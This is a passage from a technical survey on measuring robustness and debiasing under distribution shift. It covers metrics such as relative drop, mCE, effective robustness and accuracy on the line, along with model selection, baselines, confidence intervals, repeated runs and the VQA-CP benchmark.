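A corrected drop above 100% means the model does worse than guessing. When colour is reversed in the toy data, the colour model falls from 95% to 10%, a corrected drop of 189%. The reversed colour misleads the model, as word overlap misled the models that scored below 10% on the non-entailments in HANS.

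The chance level can differ between the two tests. A model that scores 60% on both MNLI and HANS has no absolute drop, but it is closer to chance on HANS, which has two labels, than on MNLI, which has three. Researchers can account for this by rescaling each accuracy as (accuracy − c) / (100 − c), where c is the chance accuracy in percent. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With equally common labels, 60% becomes 0.40 on MNLI and 0.20 on HANS, so the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. If one label is much more common than the others, the accuracy from always choosing it is a better value for c.

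### Scores that improve when a model gets worse

Suppose ordinary training gives 90% accuracy on the standard test and 70% on the shifted one, and a debiasing method gives 75% and 65%. The absolute drop falls from 20 points to 10 and the relative drop from 22% to 13%, yet the debiased model is less accurate on both tests. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem. With two equally common labels, the corrected relative drop still falls from 50% to 40%.

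A model that guesses at random is the extreme case. It scores the same on both tests, so it has no drop, and its corrected drop is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. But a drop can also shrink because a method works, as residual fitting did in the toy example. The change in ST shows whether the drop shrank for that reason or because the model got worse.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, warned about this when they used the ratio to compare image classifiers. They pointed out that an untrained network with random outputs would have a ratio of 1 for every kind of distortion, so they compared ratios only between networks with similar accuracy on undistorted images. Even a small difference in that accuracy can matter. With altered brightness, an ordinary network and one trained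 by a method called TLAT both had a ratio of 0.78. Their accuracies on undistorted images were 73.3% and 69.4%, so their accuracies with altered brightness were about 57% and 54%.

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, take the opposite view. They study open-vocabulary object detectors, which find objects in an image from a description in words, and describe the ratio as "independent of absolute performance". In their view, this allows comparisons across models and datasets. The ratio is independent in one narrow sense, because multiplying both accuracies by the same number leaves it unchanged. Their own results on COCO photographs show why that isn't enough. The scores below are mean average precision, a measure of detection quality out of 100:

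| Detector | Original images | Pixelated images | Absolute drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-GDINO-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 | 0.71 |
| FIBER-B | 49.5 | 30.8 | 18.7 | 0.62 |
| FIBER-B, fine-tuned on RefCOCO | 15.5 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning FIBER-B on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each pick out an object, cut both of its scores by about two thirds. But its ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.70, almost the same as the ratio of a detector that scored more than three times as high on both sets of images.

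Pathak and colleagues also found a roughly linear relationship between a detector's accuracy and its ratio, with fine-tuned models as the main exceptions. Ranking the detectors by ratio therefore gives largely the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that the ratio is flawed, because larger detectors may be both more accurate and better at coping with noise.

Comparisons across datasets have a similar problem, because the ratio depends on the test images as well as the detector. With strong pixelation, ratios were about 0.6 on the ODinW-13 collection, nearly twice those on COCO. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to ODinW-13's large, isolated objects, and warn that the collection can give a false impression of robustness. About half of its images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO.

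### Corruption error and Relative mCE

Another approach is to compare a model's errors with those of a fixed reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, in which each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity. Their reference is AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E(s) is the error rate at severity s, the corruption error for one type of corruption is:

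CE = Σ E_model(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s)

The sums run over the five severities. Averaging CE over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE), which Geirhos and colleagues also reported. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

A network can lower its mCE simply by making fewer errors on all images, including undistorted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second measure, which first subtracts the error on clean images:

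Relative CE = Σ [E_model(s) − E_model(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The Relative mCE is the average Relative CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 60% on average. ResNet-50's CE is then 60/80, or 75%, which looks like a clear improvement. But its Relative CE is 36.1/36.5, or 99%, because both networks' errors rose by about the same number of points.

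Hendrycks and Dietterich's results followed this pattern. Mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but they describe the changes in relative robustness as negligible. Most of the apparent progress on corrupted images came with better accuracy on ordinary images.

Relative mCE is still a drop in accuracy divided by AlexNet's drop, so a network that guesses at random gets a perfect score of zero. In the earlier example, with ordinary training as the reference, the debiased model would score 10/20, or 50%, even though it is less accurate than the ordinarily trained model on both tests.

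VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar clean errors (31.0% and 30.2%), but their mCEs are 93.5 and 84.7. The 0.8-point difference in clean error is unlikely to explain the 8.8-point gap in mCE. VGG-19 has a lower clean error (27.6%) than ResNet-18 but a higher mCE (88.9), so clean accuracy doesn't fully determine accuracy on corrupted images.

### Effective robustness

Finding pairs of models with the same standard accuracy is often impractical. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use many ordinary models to estimate what a model with a given standard accuracy would normally score on the shifted data. They call the accuracy beyond that estimate effective robustness. The calculation has five steps:

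1. Measure SS and ST for many models trained without any method for improving robustness.
2. Convert each accuracy p, written as a fraction, to a logit: logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the logit of ST from the logit of SS.
4. Use the line to predict a shifted accuracy, β(SS), for the model under test, and convert it back to a percentage.
5. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy: effective robustness ρ = ST − β(SS).

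The logit scale stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. A straight line fitted on this scale cannot predict an accuracy above 100%, as one fitted to the raw percentages could. The points also lie closer to a straight line on the logit scale.

Suppose the fitted line for some shift is logit(ST) = 0.6 × logit(SS) − 0.47. For the ordinary model with SS = 90%, the logit of SS is 2.20 and the predicted logit of ST is 0.85, which converts back to 70%. The model's actual ST is also 70%, so its effective robustness is zero. For the debiased model with SS = 75%, the line predicts an ST of 54.7%. The model scores 65%, so its effective robustness is 10.3 points.

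The debiased model still has a lower shifted accuracy than the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the method:

relative robustness τ = ST with the method − ST without it

Here τ is 65 − 70 = −5 points. Taori and colleagues consider a method useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. They call τ "relative robustness", but Pathak and colleagues use that term for the ratio ST/SS. The ratio is 0.87 for the debiased model and 0.78 for the ordinary one, so debiasing improves relative robustness by Pathak's definition and worsens it by Taori's.

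Taori and colleagues applied both measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the trend to 78 standard models and compared it with models that used special training data, data augmentation or other methods. One of the shifts, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, compares accuracy on a chosen video frame with accuracy on the worst of the frames around it. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered slightly to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this shift. Yet among the ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered shifted accuracy by 8.5 points on average. Effective robustness was still positive because standard accuracy had fallen so much that the trend predicted even lower shifted accuracy. On a second video dataset, the corresponding averages were 4.9 points of effective robustness and a 0.7-point drop in shifted accuracy.

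Few methods had positive effective robustness on the other natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by much the same procedure as the original, the best of them lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 the trend predicted. Another model, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the trend.

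The method needs enough ordinary models to fit a trend, which may not be a single straight line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines, one for models below ResNet-50's accuracy and one for models above it. Reif and Schwartz's anti-biased test sets also depend on which examples were difficult for particular models, so the trend on those sets may also bend.

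### Accuracy on the line and its critics

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) later extended the trend to many more datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted shifted against standard accuracy on a scale similar to the logit. Standard accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. In tests on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing hyperparameters, training length or the amount of data moved models along the trend line but not away from it.

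Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, models with a standard accuracy of 95% had shifted accuracies from about 50% to 95%, so a model could score tens of points above a fitted line without any debiasing. On the iWildCam camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. If researchers compared a pretrained, debiased model with the from-scratch line, they could mistake the effect of pretraining for the effect of debiasing.

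A more basic objection is that these shifts may not test reliance on biased cues. Greater reliance on a cue that is misleading in the shifted data should raise standard accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. A rising line suggests that this is not happening, at least on average. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on biased cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the cue's correlation with the label must be reversed or much weaker in the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues find that most of the leading benchmarks they examined show accuracy on the line, and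 conclude that these are unsuitable for testing robustness to biased cues.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of this danger from chest x-rays. A model learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. It could therefore miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated. If most of the patients in a shifted test set also had tubes, a model that relied more heavily on the tubes could do better on both the standard and shifted tests.

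The toy example shows how this affects effective robustness. Suppose that the ordinary models differ only in how often they follow colour instead of shape:

| Share of images on which the model follows colour | SS | ST |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 50 |
| A random half | 90 | 67.5 |
| None | 85 | 85 |

The trend now slopes downwards and passes close to the shape model. A method that removed all reliance on colour would therefore have an effective robustness near zero, even though it raised shifted accuracy from 50% to 85%. If instead every ordinary model follows colour but guesses on some share of the images, they all score 50% on the shifted data, the trend is flat, and the same shape model has an effective robustness of 35 points. The score therefore depends on both what the debiasing method does and why the ordinary models differ from one another.

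Falling trends also occur with real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained their last layers for between one and ten epochs (passes through the data), using many random seeds. For most of the ten networks, varying the number of epochs produced models whose shifted accuracy fell as their standard accuracy rose. The pattern was clearer when they trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and combined the results from all ten networks, which left a vertical band of points. Researchers who train every model for the same number of epochs could therefore miss the pattern.

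Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

Noisy labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Colored MNIST. The standard data had some wrong labels, while the shifted test had correct labels and a weaker spurious correlation. Standard and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models that did better on the standard data did worse on the shifted data. The trend stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted all the noisy labels.

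A line that rises overall can hide groups of examples for which the trend falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups and found some that contained more than half of the shifted test set. A search like this can find small groups by chance, so the large ones are stronger evidence.

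There are two replies to these criticisms. First, a rising line may accurately describe the shifts that many deployed models face. Such a benchmark can still measure how well a model copes with new cameras or later satellite images, even if it is a poor test of reliance on a particular cue. Second, effective robustness doesn't require a rising line. Taori and colleagues note that other shifts may follow different trends and that expected accuracy may depend on more than SS, such as the architecture. Any well-fitting curve can serve as β. This answers the objection about the trend's shape, but not the problem that some ordinary models may already ignore the cue, as in the table above. For a test of debiasing, τ is safer because it compares the method directly with the same model trained without it.

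### Choosing the untreated model

Even τ depends on which untreated model researchers choose, and so does any estimate of the standard accuracy that a method costs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined this choice for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, comparing their accuracy on unaltered images with several references. The average differences, in percentage points, were:

| Reference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
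|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on a public leaderboard | −12.0 | −29.5 | −17.9 |
| Best model up to the same year | −11.9 | −29.4 | −17.8 |
| Median model on the leaderboard | −11.4 | −24.3 | −9.5 |
| Same or similar architecture | −7.6 | −17.5 | −8.5 |

The CIFAR-10 column covers the larger of two groups of models, which differ in the kind of attack they are meant to resist. On ImageNet, the apparent loss of accuracy is about twice as large when the comparison is with the best model as when it is with one of the same architecture. One ImageNet model with an accuracy of 81.5% is 9.5 points below the best model but only 1.0 point below the median of those trained without extra data.

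Much of the difference between the rows arises because the leaderboard models often use stronger architectures or more data, not because of adversarial training. Matching the architecture solves only part of the problem, because Bunzel took the matched accuracies from published sources, and the two models could still differ in their training data or settings. For about half of the 186 models, no accuracy was available for the exact architecture, so the reference uses a related one. Researchers testing a debiasing method can avoid these problems by training the baseline themselves under the same conditions as the debiased model.

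### Reporting accuracies and intervals

Readers can calculate any of the simple scores from the accuracies, but they cannot recover the accuracies from a score. A results table should therefore give SS and ST for both the method and its baseline, along with the chance level. For the earlier example, it could look like this:

| Training | SS | ST | Relative drop | Change in SS | Change in ST (τ) |
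|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 70 | 22.2% | – | – |
| Debiased | 75 | 65 | 13.3% | −15 | −5 |

The last two columns show that the smaller drop is not an improvement. When the drop is negative (ST is higher than SS), as has happened on VQA-CP, they also let the reader check whether shifted accuracy rose or standard accuracy fell sharply.

A ratio needs its own interval because both of its accuracies are estimates. If the standard and shifted test sets contain n_S and n_T separate examples, and the accuracies are fractions, an approximate 95% interval is:

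ratio × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − SS) / (n_S × SS) + (1 − ST) / (n_T × ST)])

With 1,000 examples in each test set, model A's ratio of 0.80 has an interval of 0.77 to 0.84, and model B's ratio of 0.75 has an interval of 0.69 to 0.82. Model A is clearly more accurate on both tests, but the evidence that it has the higher ratio is weak.

Correcting for chance increases the uncertainty, especially for a model barely above chance, because the formula then divides by a small and uncertain number. With 1,000 examples in each set, model C's corrected drop of 37.5% has an interval of roughly 30% to 45%, and model D's corrected drop of 50% has an interval of roughly 16% to 84%. The correction reversed their ranking, but 1,000 examples per set are too few to establish which model lost the larger share.

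The formula assumes that the two test sets are independent, but they aren't for ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, where each shifted image is an altered version of a standard one. Researchers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw a random sample of the original images with replacement, keep each image together with its altered version, and recalculate the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. To compare two models, they should use the same sample for both in each repetition and record the difference between the scores, because an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

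The fitted line adds further error to effective robustness. Taori and colleagues estimated this error by refitting the line to each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. All of these intervals describe only the models already trained, and training again with the same method could give different accuracies on the same images.

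## Tuning without the shifted test set and repeating runs

A training method leaves many choices open, such as the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and when to stop. Researchers usually train several models with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a set of labelled examples separate from the training data and the final test. This step, called model selection, can matter more than the method. On CelebA, for example, a stronger penalty on large weights more than doubled Group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

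The best settings for standard data are often poor ones for shifted data. Take again the three toy models that follow colour on all, half or none of the images, and suppose that they come from three settings of ordinary training. They would score as follows on five validation measures, in percent:

| Validation measure | Follows colour on all | On half | On none | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
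| Standard data (colour right 95% of the time) | 95 | 90 | 85 | Colour |
| Different shift (colour right 90%) | 90 | 87.5 | 85 | Colour |
| Different shift (colour right 80%) | 80 | 82.5 | 85 | Shape |
| Balanced data (colour right 50%) | 50 | 67.5 | 85 | Shape |
| Worst group in the standard data | 0 | 42.5 | 85 | Shape |

Tuning on standard data therefore gives 50% on the shifted test, while tuning on balanced data gives 85%. If a paper reported the first result as the baseline and the second as the result of a new debiasing method, the method would seem to add 35 points even if it had no effect on training.

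### What each validation set requires

A random sample of the standard data is the easiest validation set to obtain. It works when the models that do best on standard data also do best on shifted data, but not when the candidates differ mainly in how much they use the cue.

In a balanced validation set, the cue does not predict the label. Building one requires cue labels and uses up rare examples that the model could otherwise have learned from. Worst-group validation accuracy also requires cue labels but doesn't require rebalancing the data. However, it is noisy when the smallest group has few examples. If only 0.5% of 1,000 validation images contradict the cue, each of those five images changes the group's accuracy by 20 points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods with little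 data and a strong cue that also predicted the label in the validation set. The shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable. They argue that earlier studies, which often had plenty of such examples for validation, overestimated how well the methods would work in practice.

Researchers can also validate on data with a different shift from the test's. In the WILDS benchmark's satellite data, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 or later. This keeps the test shift unseen, but it helps only if the cue is weak enough in the validation data. In the toy example, colour must be less reliable than shape in the validation data, which is why the 80% set leads to the shape model and the 90% set does not. Tuning for shifted accuracy also affects the source drop. WILDS uses the same tuned settings for its standard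 results, so those results are slightly lower than they could be and the gaps are slightly too small.

The last option is oracle selection, which uses the shifted test set or other examples from the same distribution. An oracle result shows that a method can produce a good model, but not that a developer could have identified it. Selecting on the same examples used for the final score, as researchers did with VQA-CP, also favours candidates that do well on them by chance.

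### Ordinary training with equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including IRM, Group DRO and DANN, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one of each dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

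They compared three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model that is most accurate on held-back images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each setting several times, omitting a different training domain each time, and picks the setting with the best average on the omitted domains. This makes sense if the test domain is like another draw from the same pool.
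- Oracle selection uses held-back images from the test domain. To limit the advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked only the final checkpoint of each setting.

The accuracies on the unseen domains, in percent, were:

| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best other algorithm, same average | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
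| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by as much as one point under any rule. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat earlier published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them. They attribute this improvement to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, so some methods may have looked good earlier because their baselines were weak.

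Colored MNIST is the exception, and it is also the dataset most relevant to debiasing, because a new domain changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, it mostly changes how the images look. IRM and ERM are level on Colored MNIST when models are selected by training-domain validation, but IRM is 11.7 points ahead with oracle selection. Some of IRM's settings therefore produced much better models, but validation on the training domains did not select them. Someone who compared oracle-tuned IRM with ERM tuned on the training domains would report a gain of 18.2 points, of which 6.5 come from giving ERM the worse selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to select a model.

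It is fairer to give every method, including the baseline, the same number of tuning trials and the same validation data than to give them all the same settings. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) varied the batch size, learning rate and architecture for seven bias-mitigation algorithms on tabular data, and argues that a single standard setting hides differences between them.

### Tuning for different mixes of groups

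Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the validation measure gradually. If p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on it, their measure is:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

Setting α to 1 weights the groups as in the standard data, and setting it to 0 weights them equally. Negative values give rare groups more weight than common ones, and values above 1 exaggerate the bias. If we group the toy images by whether colour is right or wrong, the colour model scores 95% at α = 1, 81% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 0 and 5% at α = −1. The shape model scores 85% throughout, so a modest increase in the rare group's weight is enough to select it over the colour model.

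Shrestha and colleagues first tuned seven debiasing methods and ordinary training on balanced validation accuracy. Even with this advantage, no method was best on every dataset. On CelebA, Group DRO averaged 88.5% across groups and ordinary training 80.3%. On Biased MNIST, where seven features such as background colour and texture each predict the digit 70% of the time, Group DRO scored 27.2% and ordinary training 42.0%. LfF did worse than ordinary training on CelebA, at 77.8%, but better on Biased MNIST, at 56.6%. The CelebA figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

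Shrestha and colleagues then trained each method with nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and selected models at seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men depended most on α for Group DRO, for a simpler method that reweights the groups, and for RUBi, which trains alongside a bias-only model. It varied least for IRM and an adversarial method, but neither improved on ordinary training. They also failed to reproduce LfF's published results. LfF's default setting gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others, and a much weaker setting gave the best balanced accuracy. Good settings also differed between datasets. Group DRO usually needs a low learning rate and a strong weight penalty, but on Biased MNIST every method did best with the highest learning rate and a weak penalty.

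### A selection score for biased validation data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, looked at how four earlier debiasing studies had chosen their settings and found that three did not say. They propose the Align-Conflict (AC) score, which needs no balanced validation set. If a is the accuracy on validation images that follow the cue and c the accuracy on those that contradict it, the score is their harmonic mean:

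AC = 2ac / (a + c)

The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. A model with accuracies of 90% and 10% has an ordinary average of 50% but an AC score of 18%. In the toy example, the three candidates score 0%, 58% and 85%, and the shape model has the highest score.

Lee and colleagues ran eight debiasing methods and ordinary training five times each, then compared selection by AC score with selection by average validation accuracy. The table gives the mean test accuracy of all nine, in percent. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs with age as the label and gender as the cue.

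| Dataset and share of training images that contradict the cue | Balanced test, selected by average accuracy | Balanced test, selected by AC | Contradicting images, selected by average accuracy | Contradicting images, selected by AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 32.0 | 41.3 | 24.3 | 35.2 |
| Colored MNIST, 20% | 91.3 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| Waterbirds, 0.5% | 60.8 | 66.4 | 33.3 | 52.1 |
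| Waterbirds, 20% | 76.6 | 78.1 | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 74.4 | 74.3 | 51.1 | 51.3 |

On strongly biased Waterbirds, the selection rule alone changed accuracy on the contradicting images by almost 19 points. The effect was much smaller on mildly biased Waterbirds and on BFFHQ.

Even with AC selection, the three methods that need no prior information about the cue did not consistently beat ordinary training when 20% of the images contradicted it. On BFFHQ, they scored between 83.6% and 91.0% on the balanced test, while ordinary training scored 95.5%. This agrees with Kuang and colleagues' results at low bias. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the AC score requires cue labels for the validation images. A method that trains without cue labels therefore still needs them if researchers tune it with this score.

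### Selection in recent work

Many recent comparisons rely on cue labels in this way. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This is fair between the methods, but it gives little idea of how they would perform for a developer without such labels. *SAGE* (2026) sorts its results table by whether a method used group labels in training, only for validation, or not at all. On Waterbirds, DFR, which used group labels, has a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, while DISC, which had none at any stage, has 88.7%. The gap is about 4 points, and some of it may come from other differences between the methods.

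*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by changing the use of labels within a single method, POTER, which reweights training examples to match a reference set. On Waterbirds, POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% when it used group labels for the reference set and for selection. It reached 89.3% without group labels, using average validation accuracy for selection. But the paper limits this finding to validation data that represent the test distribution. If the validation set were as biased as the training set, average accuracy could again favour models that use the cue.

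### Differences between training runs

Even with fixed settings, two runs can give different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. They kept BERT's pretrained weights the same and varied only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. The results, in percent, were:

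| Test examples | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, non-entailments aimed at word overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Of these, passive premises | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

MNLI scores barely predict which runs will do well on HANS. With a standard deviation of 12 points, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 10 points over half the time, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. A paper that compared one ordinary run with one debiased run could therefore report a large gain or loss that was due to chance. But every run failed on passive premises, so one run would have been enough to reveal that problem.

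McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work on the same 100 models supports this, finding that the models that handled word overlap well and those that handled it badly lie in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss function.

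A difference between runs on a test set may also be luck with those particular examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates this from real differences in accuracy on the underlying distribution. If q_i is the share of runs that classify example i correctly and the test set has n examples, the estimate is:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test accuracy between runs − (1/n²) Σ q_i(1 − q_i)]

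The subtracted term is the variance we would see if each run's errors on different examples were independent. After long training on CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs, but the standard deviation of the real differences was only 0.033 points. Runs that did well on half of the test set did hardly any better than average on the other half.

Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet with identical settings, accuracy varied more on shifted data. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Some runs really were better on the drawings, so a researcher who keeps the best run on shifted validation data gains an advantage over one who reports an average run. The variation was still far smaller than on HANS, so researchers need to measure it for each shift.

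### BiasBed's repeated runs and significance tests

In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) combined repeated runs with a check on model selection. They compared ERM training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven methods meant to reduce reliance on texture, including training on Stylized-ImageNet. For selected methods, they trained the network ten times and tested it after every epoch.

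On Edge, a test set of object outlines, ERM averaged 32.6% at its best epoch on the test set, but 22.6% at the epoch with the best ordinary validation accuracy. InfoDrop, a method that discards some of the network's activations to discourage the use of texture, scored 31.7% and 19.0%, respectively. ERM was ahead under both ways of choosing the epoch, but comparing InfoDrop at its best test epoch with ERM at its best validation epoch would make InfoDrop appear 9 points better.

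Kalischek and colleagues then used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. The average ranks did differ (p = 0.00045 on the datasets that did not resemble any method's training images). But in a follow-up Nemenyi test, which compares each pair of methods, none of the seven methods differed significantly from ERM at p < 0.05. The lowest p-value was 0.24, or 0.053 with the other datasets included.

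The Nemenyi test gave a p-value of 0.9 for the difference between the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet and ERM, even though they scored 58.4% and 22.6% on Edge. With ten runs each and standard deviations of about 3 points between runs, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value is high because the test uses only ranks, and the Stylized-ImageNet network ranked below ERM on some other datasets. The test assesses whether a method is better across a collection of shifts, and it can miss real differences when there are few datasets. Kalischek and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not prove two methods equal. For a claim about one particular shift, researchers should compare the runs on that shift directly.

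### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a debiasing method really raises shifted accuracy by δ points, and that runs of both the method and the baseline have a standard deviation of σ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

For a gain of 2 points, this gives:

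| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 36 |
| 12 (word overlap in HANS) | 566 |

The smaller numbers of runs should be one or two higher, because researchers must estimate σ from the same runs. Both *SAGE* and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* report three runs per method. With three runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, a study could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more.

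More runs don't make up for a small test set. If the rarest group has 180 test images, every run is tested on the same 180, so the average over runs may still be unrepresentative of the group. Extra runs at the chosen settings also don't show whether the search for those settings was lucky. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated the search itself, and their error estimates include randomness from both the search and training.

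## What went wrong with VQA-CP as a single held-out split

Tuning on the shifted test set was one of three faults in how researchers used VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors). Agrawal and colleagues designed this benchmark so that a model could not succeed by memorising the most common answer to each kind of question. It became the usual shifted test for VQA, but it has only a training set and a shifted test set, with no validation data or standard test set. Researchers filled these gaps in ways that let a model score well on many questions without using the image.

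### Splitting the data by question type and answer

VQA-CP has two versions. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the newer one, which rearranges VQA v2, the balanced dataset that Goyal and colleagues collected. The procedure has five steps:

1. Merge the training and validation questions of VQA v2. (The answers to its official test questions are not public.)
2. Group the questions that share both a question type and a correct answer. The question type is the first few words, such as "What color is the", and there are 65 types. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog belongs to another group.
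3. Assign the next free group to the test set.
4. List the words in the test groups that do not yet occur in any training group, and assign to the training set whichever free group covers most of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test set holds about a third of the data, then assign the remaining groups to the training set.

The resulting split has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Step 4 keeps unfamiliar words out of the test as far as possible, and about 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions.

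VQA-CP puts all questions with the same type and answer on the same side of the split, so a question type and answer paired in training are not paired in the test set. In the older version, the usual training answer to questions that begin "Is there a" is "no", while the correct answer in the test set is "yes". For "what sport" questions in the newer version, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test set. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, illustrates the design with bananas that are yellow in 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. The actual shift is sharper, since all questions of one type with the answer "yellow" go to the same side.

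For each question type, answers that are common in training therefore tend to be rare in testing, and vice versa. This reverses the question type as a cue, like colour in the toy example where it was right only 10% of the time. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.1% on VQA v2 but 8.8% on VQA-CP. It would have scored zero on VQA-CP if the annotators had always agreed.

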